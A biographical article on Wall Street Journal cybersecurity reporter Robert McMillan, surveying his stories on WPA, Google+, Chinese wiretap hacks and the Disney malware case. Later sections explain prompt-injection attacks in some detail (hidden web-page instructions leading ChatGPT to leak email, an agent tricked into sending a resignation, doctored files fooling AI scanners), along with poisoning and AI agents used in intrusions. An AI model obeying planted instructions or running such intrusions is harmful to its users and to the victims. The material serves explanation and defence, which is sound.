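# Robert McMillan, cybersecurity reporter at the Wall Street Journal

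## Career from the 1990s to the Journal's cybersecurity beat

Robert McMillan covers cybersecurity for The Wall Street Journal. He has written about technology since the 1990s, first for International Data Group (IDG), a publisher of computer magazines, then for Wired, and since 2015 for the Journal. According to his RSA Conference speaker biography, he writes about computer security, hackers and privacy, and hosts a Journal podcast, *Hack Me if You Can*.

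Two reporters named MacMillan, with an extra "a", have also worked at the Journal. Robert MacMillan left Reuters in early 2008 to cover publishing for the Journal, as Roush (2008) reported in *Reuters media reporter moves to WSJ*. Douglas MacMillan, a technology reporter, joined later.

### LinuxWorld and the IDG News Service

McMillan's early work at IDG was about Linux, the free operating system that the Finnish programmer Linus Torvalds began writing in 1991. IDG launched LinuxWorld, a web-only magazine for professional Linux users, in October 1998, according to Writers Write's *IDG Announces Launch of LinuxWorld Magazine* (1998). McMillan was its senior editor when he met Torvalds for a drink on the day Intel announced an investment in the Linux company Red Hat. Linux Today's *One on one with Linus Torvalds* promoted their conversation, which ranged from Intel's forthcoming Merced chip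 to Microsoft and "total world domination", a standing joke among Linux users. McMillan also served as the magazine's editor in chief.

In 2003 McMillan began covering enterprise technology for the IDG News Service. Two years later he made computer security his beat.

The IDG News Service supplied stories mainly to publications within one company. *Grant Gross*, Gross's page about his own career, calls it the internal wire service of the group that published PCWorld, Macworld and Computerworld. A reporter filed a story once, and editors at any of these titles could run it, shorten it or change its headline.

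In November 2008, McMillan reported that two researchers, Erik Tews and Martin Beck, had partially broken Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a standard for encrypting wireless traffic so that people nearby cannot read it. WPA had come out in 2003 with protections that the older standard, Wired Equivalent Privacy, lacked. In *Once thought safe, WPA Wi-Fi encryption is cracked*, McMillan (2008) wrote that the researchers could read data sent from a router to a laptop and could send the laptop bogus information, but could not read data sent from the laptop to the router. Their method attacked the Temporal Key Integrity Protocol (TKIP), the part of WPA that manages its encryption keys. It took 12 to 15 minutes, according to Dragos Ruiu, who organised the Tokyo conference where Tews was going to present the work the following week.

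Network World, an IDG title, carried the story on November 6, and a security mailing list sent the opening to its subscribers the same day. Nextgov, a news site about technology in the US government, ran a three-sentence version credited only to IDG News Service, *Once thought safe, WPA encryption is cracked* (2008). Three months later, PC World Philippines published McMillan's report as *WPA Wi-Fi encryption cracked for the first time* (2009).

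Security specialists objected to the word "cracked". Zoller (2008), in *Re*, a reply on the mailing list Full Disclosure, wrote the next day that "WPA is not cracked". He said the researchers had found a way to attack TKIP, and that, as far as he knew, WPA was still safe for anyone who used it with the stronger AES encryption. Swoyer (2008), in *Organizations Urged To Update WPA After Security Crack*, also said the danger was limited to networks running TKIP, and added that an attacker could not completely recover a TKIP key. McMillan's wording was too strong on that last point, since he had written of a way to "break" the key. He was more careful elsewhere, using the word "partially" in his first sentence and specifying which direction of traffic was safe. None of the headlines kept the qualification. He was also writing a week before the researchers explained their method in public. Like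 many wire reporters, he had to get the details from people who already knew them, and the conference organiser had an obvious interest in the talk.

### Flaws, fixes and break-ins

Much of the beat consisted of vulnerabilities in widely used software and the urgent efforts to fix them. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the owner did not allow, and a patch is an update that fixes it. Microsoft normally released patches once a month, but on October 23, 2008 it issued one outside that schedule for a flaw in the Server service of Windows. Microsoft explained in *Critical Product Vulnerability* (2008) that an attacker could send a specially built network request to an affected computer and make it run code of the attacker's choosing. The flaw was in every version of Windows that Microsoft then supported, and the company had not rushed out a critical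 patch since April 2007.

McMillan covered the episode in a series of stories, which IT World Canada still lists in its archive of his work, *Robert McMillan*. The first reported that a patch would be released at 1 p.m. Eastern time and that Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 were most at risk, with Vista and Server 2008 in less danger. People who ran a company's computers could use this to decide which machines to deal with first, and when.

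His next story reported that the security company Immunity had needed only two hours to write an exploit, code or a technique for using a vulnerability. Criminals had a head start on Immunity, as Microsoft (2008) told customers in a webcast that it had already seen "limited, targeted attacks". A patch also creates a new danger for anyone slow to install it, because others can find the flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2008), which monitors attacks across the internet, expected the release to teach many more hackers how to exploit this flaw, and warned of a major worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm called Conficker arrived within weeks and infected millions of computers.

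Other stories covered breaches, in which someone gains access to systems or data without permission, sometimes with no software flaw involved, only a stolen or guessed password. In September 2008 McMillan reported that hackers had broken into the Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then the Republican candidate for US vice president, and posted its contents on the web. He also followed breaches after the first headlines. One of his 2008 pieces, listed by IT World Canada, was about an employee whom the retailer TJX fired for talking about its security after a huge theft of customers' credit and debit card data. Another was about Terry Childs, a network administrator for the city of San Francisco, who was under arrest and refusing to hand over the password to the city's network.

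McMillan published frequently in Network World, whose archive lists ten of his stories from December 18, 2008 to January 8, 2009. Most would take two or three minutes to read. He reported that CheckFree, an online bill-payment company, was warning five million customers after a hack, that researchers had got past a security feature in Intel's vPro business chips, and that the websites of Microsoft and the US tax authority were unwittingly helping sellers of fake antivirus software. He also covered general technology news, including severed undersea cables and Apple's departure from the Macworld trade show. The archive runs to 143 pages, which would make about 1,400 pieces at ten stories a page.

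In March 2010, the SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security professionals, gave awards to ten journalists at the RSA Conference in San Francisco. A panel of 75 fellow journalists chose them from 25 finalists, and McMillan came second, according to the SANS Institute's *First Annual Top Journalist of 2010 Awards Announced* (2010). Brian Krebs, formerly of the Washington Post, came first with twice as many votes as everyone else combined. The other winners included Kevin Poulsen and Kim Zetter of Wired, the magazine McMillan joined the following year. The award recognised McMillan's work as a whole, and SANS credited him with covering computer security since 1996 and breaking stories on it since 2005. One panel member said he "seems to never sleep, an admirable quality in a wire reporter", and praised him for tending not to sensationalise.

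### Wired and the Puerto Rico conference

In October 2011, McMillan moved to Wired Enterprise, Wired magazine's business technology section. His main focus shifted from security to corporate computing, bitcoin and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

In January 2015 McMillan wrote about a conference that the Future of Life Institute had held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5. The institute, a think tank founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, had brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers. It kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, as it explains in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). It announced the meeting only after it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. McMillan therefore had to rely on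 what participants would tell him afterwards and on what the institute released.

Much of the interest came from the guest list. All three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought in 2014, were there: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google, also attended. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave the overview talk on AI's long-term future. The programme brought together the people building AI and people who had been writing about its dangers for years, among them the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

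Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke on the Sunday evening in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The term goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described the idea in 1965. If engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, and ability may climb far faster than people can follow or correct. The argument depends on each round of improvement making the next one easier, or at least no harder. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the machines get more capable, progress slows down. The organisers left open whether an intelligence explosion was possible and asked what would follow if it were. They asked whether anyone could contain such a system, and whether "friendly AI", a system whose aims stay compatible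 with human welfare, was feasible and likely.

Two of the conference's four themed sessions dealt with nearer-term concerns. Saturday evening's covered how to collect the economic gains from AI while limiting the harm to workers. On Monday, the lawyers and ethicists discussed military systems, AI in finance, criminal uses of AI, and liability. To illustrate the liability problem, the organisers said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers could expect 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks. Participants also circulated an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. One of them recorded signing it in a note for the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

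McMillan framed all this around the state of the technology. *Ai Yai Yai*, an item in the daily news digest NextDraft, introduced his article as being about the arrival of AI and why it "really worries the world's brightest minds". It picked out a passage giving the reasoning: computer vision and speech recognition were starting to work, AI development was accelerating, and "that's making it more urgent to look at this issue." A phone that understands speech is no evidence that a machine can redesign itself, but such progress does affect how much time is available to study the problem. In 2015 it was reasonable to think there was less time than people had assumed. The phrase about bright minds deserves more caution, because the institute picked its own guests. Their presence could show that some very senior researchers took the risks seriously, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

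The article predates OpenAI, which Musk and Sutskever helped to found in December 2015. The institute held a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. By then CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, was already calling the first meeting a landmark. The general-purpose AI that guests in Puerto Rico discussed as a prospect has since become an everyday commercial product.

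The Puerto Rico conference was about AI safety, the wider effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. McMillan's later AI stories for the Journal are mostly about AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting everyone else from attacks made with AI. The two overlap, but AI security usually involves an adversary who is trying to make something go wrong. McMillan was familiar with adversaries from years of covering software flaws and break-ins.

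### The move to the Journal

McMillan joined the Journal in about the spring of 2015, initially to cover cloud computing (computing power and storage that companies rent over the internet) and business software sold by subscription. The date is based on a June 2016 staff memo in which Jason Dean, the paper's global technology editor, wrote that McMillan had arrived "just over a year ago". The memo, published on June 6 in *WSJ names cybersecurity, software reporters* (Roush, 2016), announced McMillan's move to the cybersecurity beat. Rachael King, who had covered big enterprise software companies for the paper's CIO Journal, took over his old beat.

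Dean mentioned that McMillan had already begun reporting on security that year, with stories about Apple's fight with the federal government over an iPhone. The FBI wanted Apple to write software to help it unlock the phone of a gunman in the December 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would put its other customers at risk. The government dropped the case in March 2016 after an outside party provided an exploit of the kind McMillan had covered at IDG. This time the buyer was a law enforcement agency, and the dispute had become front-page news.

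## Breaches, spies and fraud, and the colleagues who share his byline

At the Journal, McMillan kept covering security flaws and break-ins, but he had more room to ask who made the decisions behind them. Some of his best-known stories outside AI are about an official who wrote a bad rule and a company that kept quiet about a bug. He reported several of the larger stories with colleagues from other beats.

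### The author of the password rules

In August 2017 McMillan published an interview in which Bill Burr, a retired manager at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that most of the password advice he had written in 2003 was wrong. In eight pages, Burr had told people to invent awkward words full of capitals, numbers and obscure characters, and to change them regularly. Federal agencies, universities and large companies based their own rules on this advice, which McMillan called "a sort of Hammurabi Code of passwords", in a passage that MacDailyNews (2017) quoted.

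The rules were meant to make passwords hard to guess. There are about six quadrillion ways to fill eight places with the 94 letters, digits and symbols on a US keyboard, and trying them all is a lot of work even for a fast computer. But people do not choose at random. When a website demands a capital, a number and a symbol, many take an ordinary word, capitalise the first letter, swap another letter for a digit that looks like it, and put an exclamation mark near the end. An attacker who knows these habits might try a thousand variations of each of 10,000 common words, which takes only ten million guesses. Changing passwords regularly does not help much either, because people change as little as they can. McMillan's example, repeated in The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, was changing "Pa55word!1" to "Pa55word!2".

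Burr said he had looked for data on the passwords people used, found none, and had to finish the paper quickly. By 2017 hackers had leaked so many passwords that researchers could study real ones. NIST had already replaced Burr's advice that June, and the new rules dropped the expiry dates and special characters, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Man who created modern password management rules says he was largely mistaken*. The security blog Bentham's Gaze pointed out that NIST's new version largely followed guidance the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published in 2015.

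The rule change was therefore already known, and McMillan added Burr's own account of how the old rules came about, including the line "Much of what I did I now regret." Burr's regret is weak evidence that the advice was bad, and the leaked passwords are much better evidence. But he was the best person to explain how a hurried guess became standard practice for more than a decade.

### The Google+ bug

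On October 8, 2018, McMillan and Douglas MacMillan used documents that Google had not meant to publish to report that the company had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network, Google+, and had decided not to tell them. *Washington Post hires MacMillan to cover corporate accountability* (Roush, 2019) describes MacMillan as covering technology policy from San Francisco, with an interest in how tech companies acquire and use power. That interest suited the story, which was more about Google's handling of the flaw than the flaw itself.

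Google+ users could connect outside apps to their accounts. An app was supposed to see the user's own profile and anything the user's friends had made public. The bug also let it see details those friends had shared with the user but not made public, such as an email address, birth date or relationship status, even if the friends had never installed the app. The bug was open from 2015 until March 2018, when Google's investigators found and fixed it. As many as 500,000 users and 438 outside developers were involved, according to the digital rights group Access Now.

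The Journal's reporters had seen internal documents and talked to people briefed on the incident. In a memo shared with senior executives, Google's legal and policy staff warned that going public would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest", according to the extract in MacDailyNews (2018). They also expected comparisons with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. That scandal broke the same month Google found its bug.

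Google replied in a blog post the same day. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Google did not disclose security bug because it feared regulation, says report* (2018), it said it decides whether to notify people by looking at the type of data, whether it can identify whom to tell, whether there is evidence of misuse, and whether users could do anything about it. Google said these criteria had not required it to alert anyone. It had found no evidence that a developer had misused the data, but this was not very reassuring, because Google said it kept the relevant logs for only two weeks and so could not check most of the roughly three years in which the bug was open.

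Google's lawyers had also advised that the law did not require disclosure, as IAPP's *Google to clamp down on third-party access after discovering privacy glitch* noted from the Journal's story. The privacy lawyer Al Saikali explained to the Journal that the United States had no federal law on notifying people of breaches, only differing state laws, and he predicted class actions. His firm reproduced his comments in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Saikali Talks to The Wall Street Journal About Google+ Data Breach* (2018). Google's lawyers' advice makes it hard to say how much the fear of regulators mattered. The reporters wrote that Google had kept quiet "in part" because of that fear, which seems about right. Access Now said that avoiding questions from policymakers was no legitimate reason to withhold the information from users.

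The day the story ran, Google announced that it would close Google+ to consumers. Within the week, senators had asked the company to explain its delay in disclosing the bug (Gary Price, 2018, *Digital Privacy*). In December, Google moved the closure up because of a second bug, which affected about 52.5 million users (Emily Price, 2018, *Google is Shutting Google+ Down Even Sooner After a New Leak*). This time Google disclosed the bug itself, about a month after it appeared. Saikali was right about the lawsuits. Google settled with users for $7.5 million, and in 2024 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had misled them by hiding the first bug.

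### Chinese hackers in the wiretap systems

Six years later, McMillan was one of four reporters on a much bigger story, about espionage. *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* (Krouse, Volz and colleagues, 2024) reported on October 5 that hackers tied to the Chinese government had broken into the networks of several US broadband providers. The providers included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to the longer extract in Slashdot's post of the same title. The hackers may have reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

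Those systems exist because a 1994 law requires phone companies to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can listen in. The law was later extended to broadband. A spy who gets into such a system can gain access to people's communications, and the list of requests may show whom the US government is watching. A Chinese intelligence officer who saw that list could find out which Chinese agents the FBI had identified, and warn them. Security researchers had argued for decades that someone else would eventually use the access built for police.

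The reporters relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter" and worded their claims cautiously. They wrote that the hackers "might have held access" for months or longer and had also reached more general internet traffic. Readers could not tell whether the hackers had taken any wiretap data, or judge who the sources were and why they were talking. On November 13, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the hackers had copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests, which bore out the central concern of the Journal's story.

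The known scale of the campaign grew over the following weeks. Federal authorities had confirmed in October that hackers linked to China had targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president. By early December, the White House said the campaign had affected at least eight US telecom companies and dozens of countries, Fortune (2024) reported. US officials thought the hackers were mainly interested in very senior people in government. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and said the United States should stop its own cyberattacks on other countries.

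Hackers can still reach surveillance records. In 2026 suspected Chinese hackers breached one of the FBI's own wiretap systems and compromised data on surveillance targets, according to HSToday's *FBI Labels China-Linked Hack of Surveillance System a “Major Cyber Incident”*. The bureau told Congress it had classed the breach as a "major incident", a formal category under federal data security law.

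A story like this is difficult for a cybersecurity reporter to do alone, because the victims were companies but many of the people who understood the damage worked in law enforcement and intelligence. Dustin Volz came to the Journal from Reuters to cover cybersecurity and intelligence from Washington, as Talking Biz News reported when the paper hired him. He had written about hacks of federal agencies and, at National Journal, about the long effort in Congress to limit National Security Agency surveillance. Aruna Viswanatha covered the Justice Department, whose investigators use the wiretap systems. The fourth reporter, Sarah Krouse, wrote with McMillan again in 2025, about a Disney employee who downloaded a malicious AI tool.

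### Hack Me If You Can

The sources in all these stories were officials, insiders or experts. McMillan had covered cybercrime for more than 20 years without meeting a criminal hacker face to face, according to the description of The Wall Street Journal's *Hack Me If You Can, Part 1* (2022). The first he met was Dmitry Smilyanets, a Russian who had managed one of his country's most notorious hacking teams. Smilyanets became the subject of the podcast series, which McMillan hosted.

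The series began in June 2022 on *The Journal.*, the paper's daily news podcast. The 41-minute first episode starts with Smilyanets's childhood during the fall of the Soviet Union. He belonged to a generation who learned to hack in the early days of the internet, first stealing passwords and later targeting large American companies. The series then follows the US effort to catch him. It ends with his choice between decades in prison and helping the government stop other hackers, according to the Journal's trailer, *Introducing* (2022).

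In 2013 US prosecutors charged Smilyanets and four other men over the theft of more than 160 million credit and debit card numbers. Prosecutors said that the others broke into companies and copied the numbers, and that Smilyanets sold them to people who put them on blank cards to withdraw cash or buy goods. They listed Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, among the victims. Smilyanets pleaded guilty, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served, a little over four years. He then went to work for Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers for its clients.

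McMillan had reported on card theft since his IDG days, usually from the side of the retailer or the bank. He could ask Smilyanets how someone gets into the business, how a hacking team divides the work, and why a young Russian with computer skills might see it as a career. Breach notices and indictments explain little of that. But Smilyanets had an obvious interest in how his story came across, since he now earned his living using the same knowledge in security. Court records can confirm the thefts and the sentence, but listeners depend largely on Smilyanets's own account for his motives and early life.

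## Attacks on AI systems, and malware disguised as AI software

Eight years after McMillan wrote about the Puerto Rico conference, more than 100 million people, including hackers, had used ChatGPT. Headlines about AI and hacking often conflate two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker exploits how an AI system works, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal its user's email. In the other, the attacker disguises ordinary malware as an AI program, because many people want to try AI programs. The two call for different precautions. Someone who never installs unfamiliar software is fairly safe from a fake AI program, but can still have data stolen when a chatbot summarises a malicious web page.

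### Prompt injection

The Journal covered attacks on AI systems in an August 2023 article, which a business site reposted as Dow Jones' *With AI, Hackers Can Simply Talk Computers Into Misbehaving* (2023). The repost credits only Dow Jones. McMillan is a likely author given his beat, but the article is weaker evidence of his work than a signed story would be.

It opened with Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had used plain English to get ChatGPT to read his email, summarise it and post the summary on the internet. He asked the chatbot to summarise a web page on which he had written text that began by announcing, in capitals, that new, important instructions followed. ChatGPT then began acting on the text instead of summarising it. Rehberger was attacking himself, but a criminal could have set up a similar page and waited for other people's chatbots to open it.

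Most ChatGPT accounts were not at risk, because the attack needed a test feature that connected the chatbot to other apps. The software developer Simon Willison had drawn attention to the finding in May. Willison wrote in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that the attack involved one plug-in that fetched web pages and another with access to Gmail. He said it was the first working demonstration he had seen of this kind of theft involving ChatGPT's plug-ins.

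The technique, called prompt injection, involves hiding instructions in material an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Journal that it works because these systems do not always properly separate their instructions from the data they process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem more fully using the example of a recruiter's AI tool. The developer writes an instruction to score each CV against the job requirements, and the software adds an applicant's CV. Both reach the language model as a single stretch of text. The model produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing built into that process distinguishes the developer's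 instructions from the CV the model is meant to assess. If the CV contains a hidden line telling the system to approve it, the model may well do so.

OpenAI told the Journal it had put in a fix to block Rehberger's attack. Zapier, which made the plug-in with access to Gmail, changed its software to require an authenticated confirmation. On his blog, Embrace The Red, Rehberger explained in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* that the authentication mattered because an attacker who was already steering ChatGPT could have it click an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. There were other ways to get data out, including one Rehberger described in a talk to the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. Microsoft and Anthropic had closed that route in their chatbots and OpenAI had decided not to, according to the talk's abstract, CCC's *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*. OpenAI's statement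 was fair as a reply about one attack, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company had dealt with the whole problem.

In April 2023 Google added AI to VirusTotal, its service for analysing suspicious files, to write a short description of each uploaded program. Within hours an anonymous hacker called Eatscrayon had altered some code in a tool that criminals use, and the AI described the tool as "able to create puppies", according to screenshots seen by the Journal. An analyst who trusted such a description might let a dangerous file through. Google said its system had since become better at spotting files doctored this way. In 2025 the security company Check Point found a malicious file on VirusTotal containing text meant to make AI scanners report it as harmless, as reported in TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way*. The attempt failed. TechRadar called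 it the first malware caught trying to "talk" to an AI detection tool, though Eatscrayon had done something close to it two years before.

### Poisoning, extraction and the Defcon contest

The 2023 article also mentioned data poisoning and extraction, which are easy to confuse with prompt injection. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and the finished model then gives misleading results. Prompt injection leaves the model unchanged and takes effect when the model processes the hostile text. In an extraction attack, someone gets a model to reveal information it holds, such as a company's secrets. Rehberger's demonstration also leaked information, but the emails came from his inbox, not from the model. Poisoning the recruiter's tool would mean slipping doctored CVs and scores into its training data, while extraction would mean getting the tool to reveal details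 of past applicants it had trained on.

NIST, the agency where Burr wrote his password rules, also treats these as separate classes of attack in its guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to an OECD summary, the guide also covers evasion, in which an attacker disguises something so that an AI system misjudges it. The article's oldest example of an attack was an evasion from 2004, when John Graham-Cumming trained an AI system to get past a spam filter he had built.

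The article came out just before Defcon, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, so it describes the public contest planned there but not the results. The organisers planned to let as many as 150 hackers at a time attack AI systems from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Contestants could earn points for prompt injections, for finding bias, or for breaking a system's safety mechanisms, and the best would win AI computers with Nvidia chips. Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, said nobody could test everything, so people had to "try things and see what happens". Such a contest is a good way to find flaws that a company's own staff have missed, but a much less good way to show that a system is secure, since the next person may try something no contestant thought of.

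Narayanan warned that as more apps used language models to decide where to send people's data, there would be more opportunities to trick the models.

### How far companies have solved it

Companies have since built the kind of software Narayanan was worried about. OpenAI's Atlas browser includes an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, including on sites where the user is logged in. A planted instruction could therefore make it forward private email, delete files or send money.

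OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tried to find such attacks before criminals did. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker, rewarding it when an attack worked. The model could test a planted text on a simulated copy of the browser agent, receive a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The company then trained the agent to resist such attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

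Even so, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams against people. That admission deserves some weight because the company has a browser to promote. Its claims of progress are harder to judge because it gave no figures for how often attacks still succeeded. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an email attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in testing.

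David C was just as doubtful about a complete fix. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, for example, a box on a web page. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs the text as a command. He argued that a language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to prioritize the developers' instructions, or scan for suspicious wording, and some of this makes attacks harder. But an attacker can rephrase a blocked instruction in endless ways. David C thanks Rehberger in his post for discussions, so their views are not entirely independent, although the technical argument does not depend on who makes it.

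The more promising approach is to limit what a deceived system can do. David C passed on a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that an AI system should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, for as long as it is processing that text. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then not use any tool that the stranger couldn't. This gives up some of the convenience that makes agents attractive, because the assistant could read the email but not act on it.

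In June 2026 a researcher at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August OWASP put it at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications for the third year in a row. But Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had gone by recorded incidents alone. OWASP said companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that criminals have easier ways to steal data.

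### The Disney hack

McMillan and Sarah Krouse described one of those easier ways in *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (The Wall Street Journal, February 2025). They reported that a year earlier, a Disney employee named Matthew Van Andel was trying out new AI technology on his home computer and downloaded a free program from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The program made images from written descriptions, as advertised, but it also gave a hacker access to his computer.

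The reporters connected the case with infostealers, malware that copies passwords and login data from a computer. Hackers hide these programs in downloads and sell what they collect. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, found that attackers used stolen login details in nearly 40% of financially motivated intrusions in 2024, about twice the 2022 rate. Home computers had become a convenient way into companies because so many employees started working from home during the pandemic.

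The hacker got into 1Password, the password manager where Van Andel kept his passwords. The hacker also took session cookies, files that keep a browser logged in to a website, and used them to reach the Slack service where Disney employees exchanged messages. Many of Van Andel's accounts had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. But he had not turned it on for 1Password itself, and he used 1Password for the second proof too, so anyone who got into it had both.

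A second factor might not have protected him, though. A 1Password spokesman told the Journal that an attacker has "nearly unrestricted access" once a program on the computer is recording what the user types. An attacker with stolen session cookies can also get into an account without logging in.

Van Andel found out on July 11, 2024, when a stranger on the chat service Discord mentioned a conversation Van Andel had had on Disney's Slack. He called the company's cyber response team, which confirmed that someone had broken into his Slack account but saw nothing suspicious on his work laptop. The antivirus program on his home computer had missed the malware, but a second one he installed found it almost immediately. The next morning the hacker published more than 44 million Disney messages, along with all the logins in Van Andel's 1Password account. The Disney files included private customer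 information, employees' passport numbers and revenue figures for the theme parks and streaming services.

Disney dismissed Van Andel eleven days after the ordeal began, telling him that a review of his work laptop had found he had accessed pornographic material on it. He denies this, but a Disney spokesman said the review firmly refuted his denial. Van Andel lost his health insurance and about $200,000 in bonuses, and in December his lawyer demanded an eight-figure settlement. The reporters gave both sides but no independent evidence to settle the dispute. According to their headline, the hack ruined his life, but by Disney's account it was only the reason the company examined the laptop.

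On March 5, McMillan explained how the hack had happened and how listeners could protect themselves, in an interview with host Charlotte Gartenberg for The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *A Disney Worker, an AI Tool and the Hack* (2025). The episode's description says Van Andel downloaded the program "to help with his workflow", which suggests he did it for work. The article says he was experimenting at home, and it is more reliable because it is the reporters' own signed account.

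### The guilty plea

On May 1, 2025, federal prosecutors announced that Ryan Mitchell Kramer, a 25-year-old from Santa Clarita, California, had agreed to plead guilty to two felonies: accessing a computer and obtaining information, and threatening to damage a protected computer. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer* supports most of what McMillan and Krouse had written about the hacker. Kramer had told Van Andel he belonged to a Russia-based hacktivist group called NullBulge. The reporters wrote that security researchers thought NullBulge was most likely a single American, and Kramer's plea agreement confirmed that the Russian group did not exist.

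Prosecutors dated the download to "sometime in April and May of 2024", but the Journal dated it to February and reported that the hacker had been on the computer for five months. The plea agreement is more authoritative because Kramer accepted it in a criminal case, though its date is vague. It also includes details missing from the article. Kramer took about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Disney Slack channels in May 2024, and at least two other people downloaded his program and had their accounts broken into.

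Kramer pleaded guilty to both charges and was sentenced to 15 months in prison, MyNewsLA reported. He was sentenced on May 15, 2026, going by the date of Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026).

### Whether it was an AI incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes The Wall Street Journal's story in Incident 950, under a title that refers to "AI-Powered Malware". That title is misleading, because neither the reporters nor the prosecutors described any use of AI in the break-in. According to 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*, Kramer hid the malicious code in an extension for ComfyUI, a popular program for running the image generator Stable Diffusion. The code gave him access to the computer, and he did not need to trick an AI model. The theft could have happened the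 same way if he had hidden the code in a free video editor.

A reader commenting on security writer Bruce Schneier's post about the case (Schneier, 2025) asked whether the AI had mattered at all, or whether this was the decades-old trick of "malware posing as useful software". A second antivirus program found the malware quickly, which suggests it was the old trick.

There is still an argument for keeping the case in the database. Kramer targeted AI users in particular, and enthusiasts keen to try the newest tools may install code from strangers, which is relevant to anyone studying the risks of the AI boom. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses a narrower concept. In *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), it classed OpenAI's warning about Atlas as an "AI hazard" because the use of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. The harm at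 Disney was real, but it did not come from an AI system. Calling it an AI incident without saying so could lead people to seek the wrong remedy, since no improvement to an AI model would have stopped Kramer.

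## AI used to carry out attacks

Kramer broke into Disney's Slack himself. In late 2025 the Journal began reporting on hackers who used AI for much of that work. One story was about Chinese spies using Anthropic's Claude, another about an experiment at Stanford, and a third about a wave of attacks in October 2026. Only the October story can be firmly attributed to McMillan, because a Russian translation carries his byline. The AI Incident Database's copy of the Claude story has no byline, and Stanford Law School's notice of the experiment story leaves the author's name blank.

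### Assisting a hacker or running the attack

For years hackers have asked chatbots for help with single tasks, such as wording a fraudulent email. An AI agent can do more because it acts on results. It scans a network, picks a machine that looks weak, tries an attack, and chooses its next step based on what happens. Security professionals do the same work legally in a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. They use much the same steps and tools as criminals, but they have the owner's permission, which an AI model usually has no way to check.

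How much of an attack the AI runs depends mostly on who decides what to do next. In the summer of 2025, the security company Volexity spotted hackers backed by China using language models to pick targets, draft emails and write malware. This counts as assistance, even though the models did a lot. In a case from October 2026, criminals who spread ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files for payment) let AI agents work on the intrusions but approved the steps themselves. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

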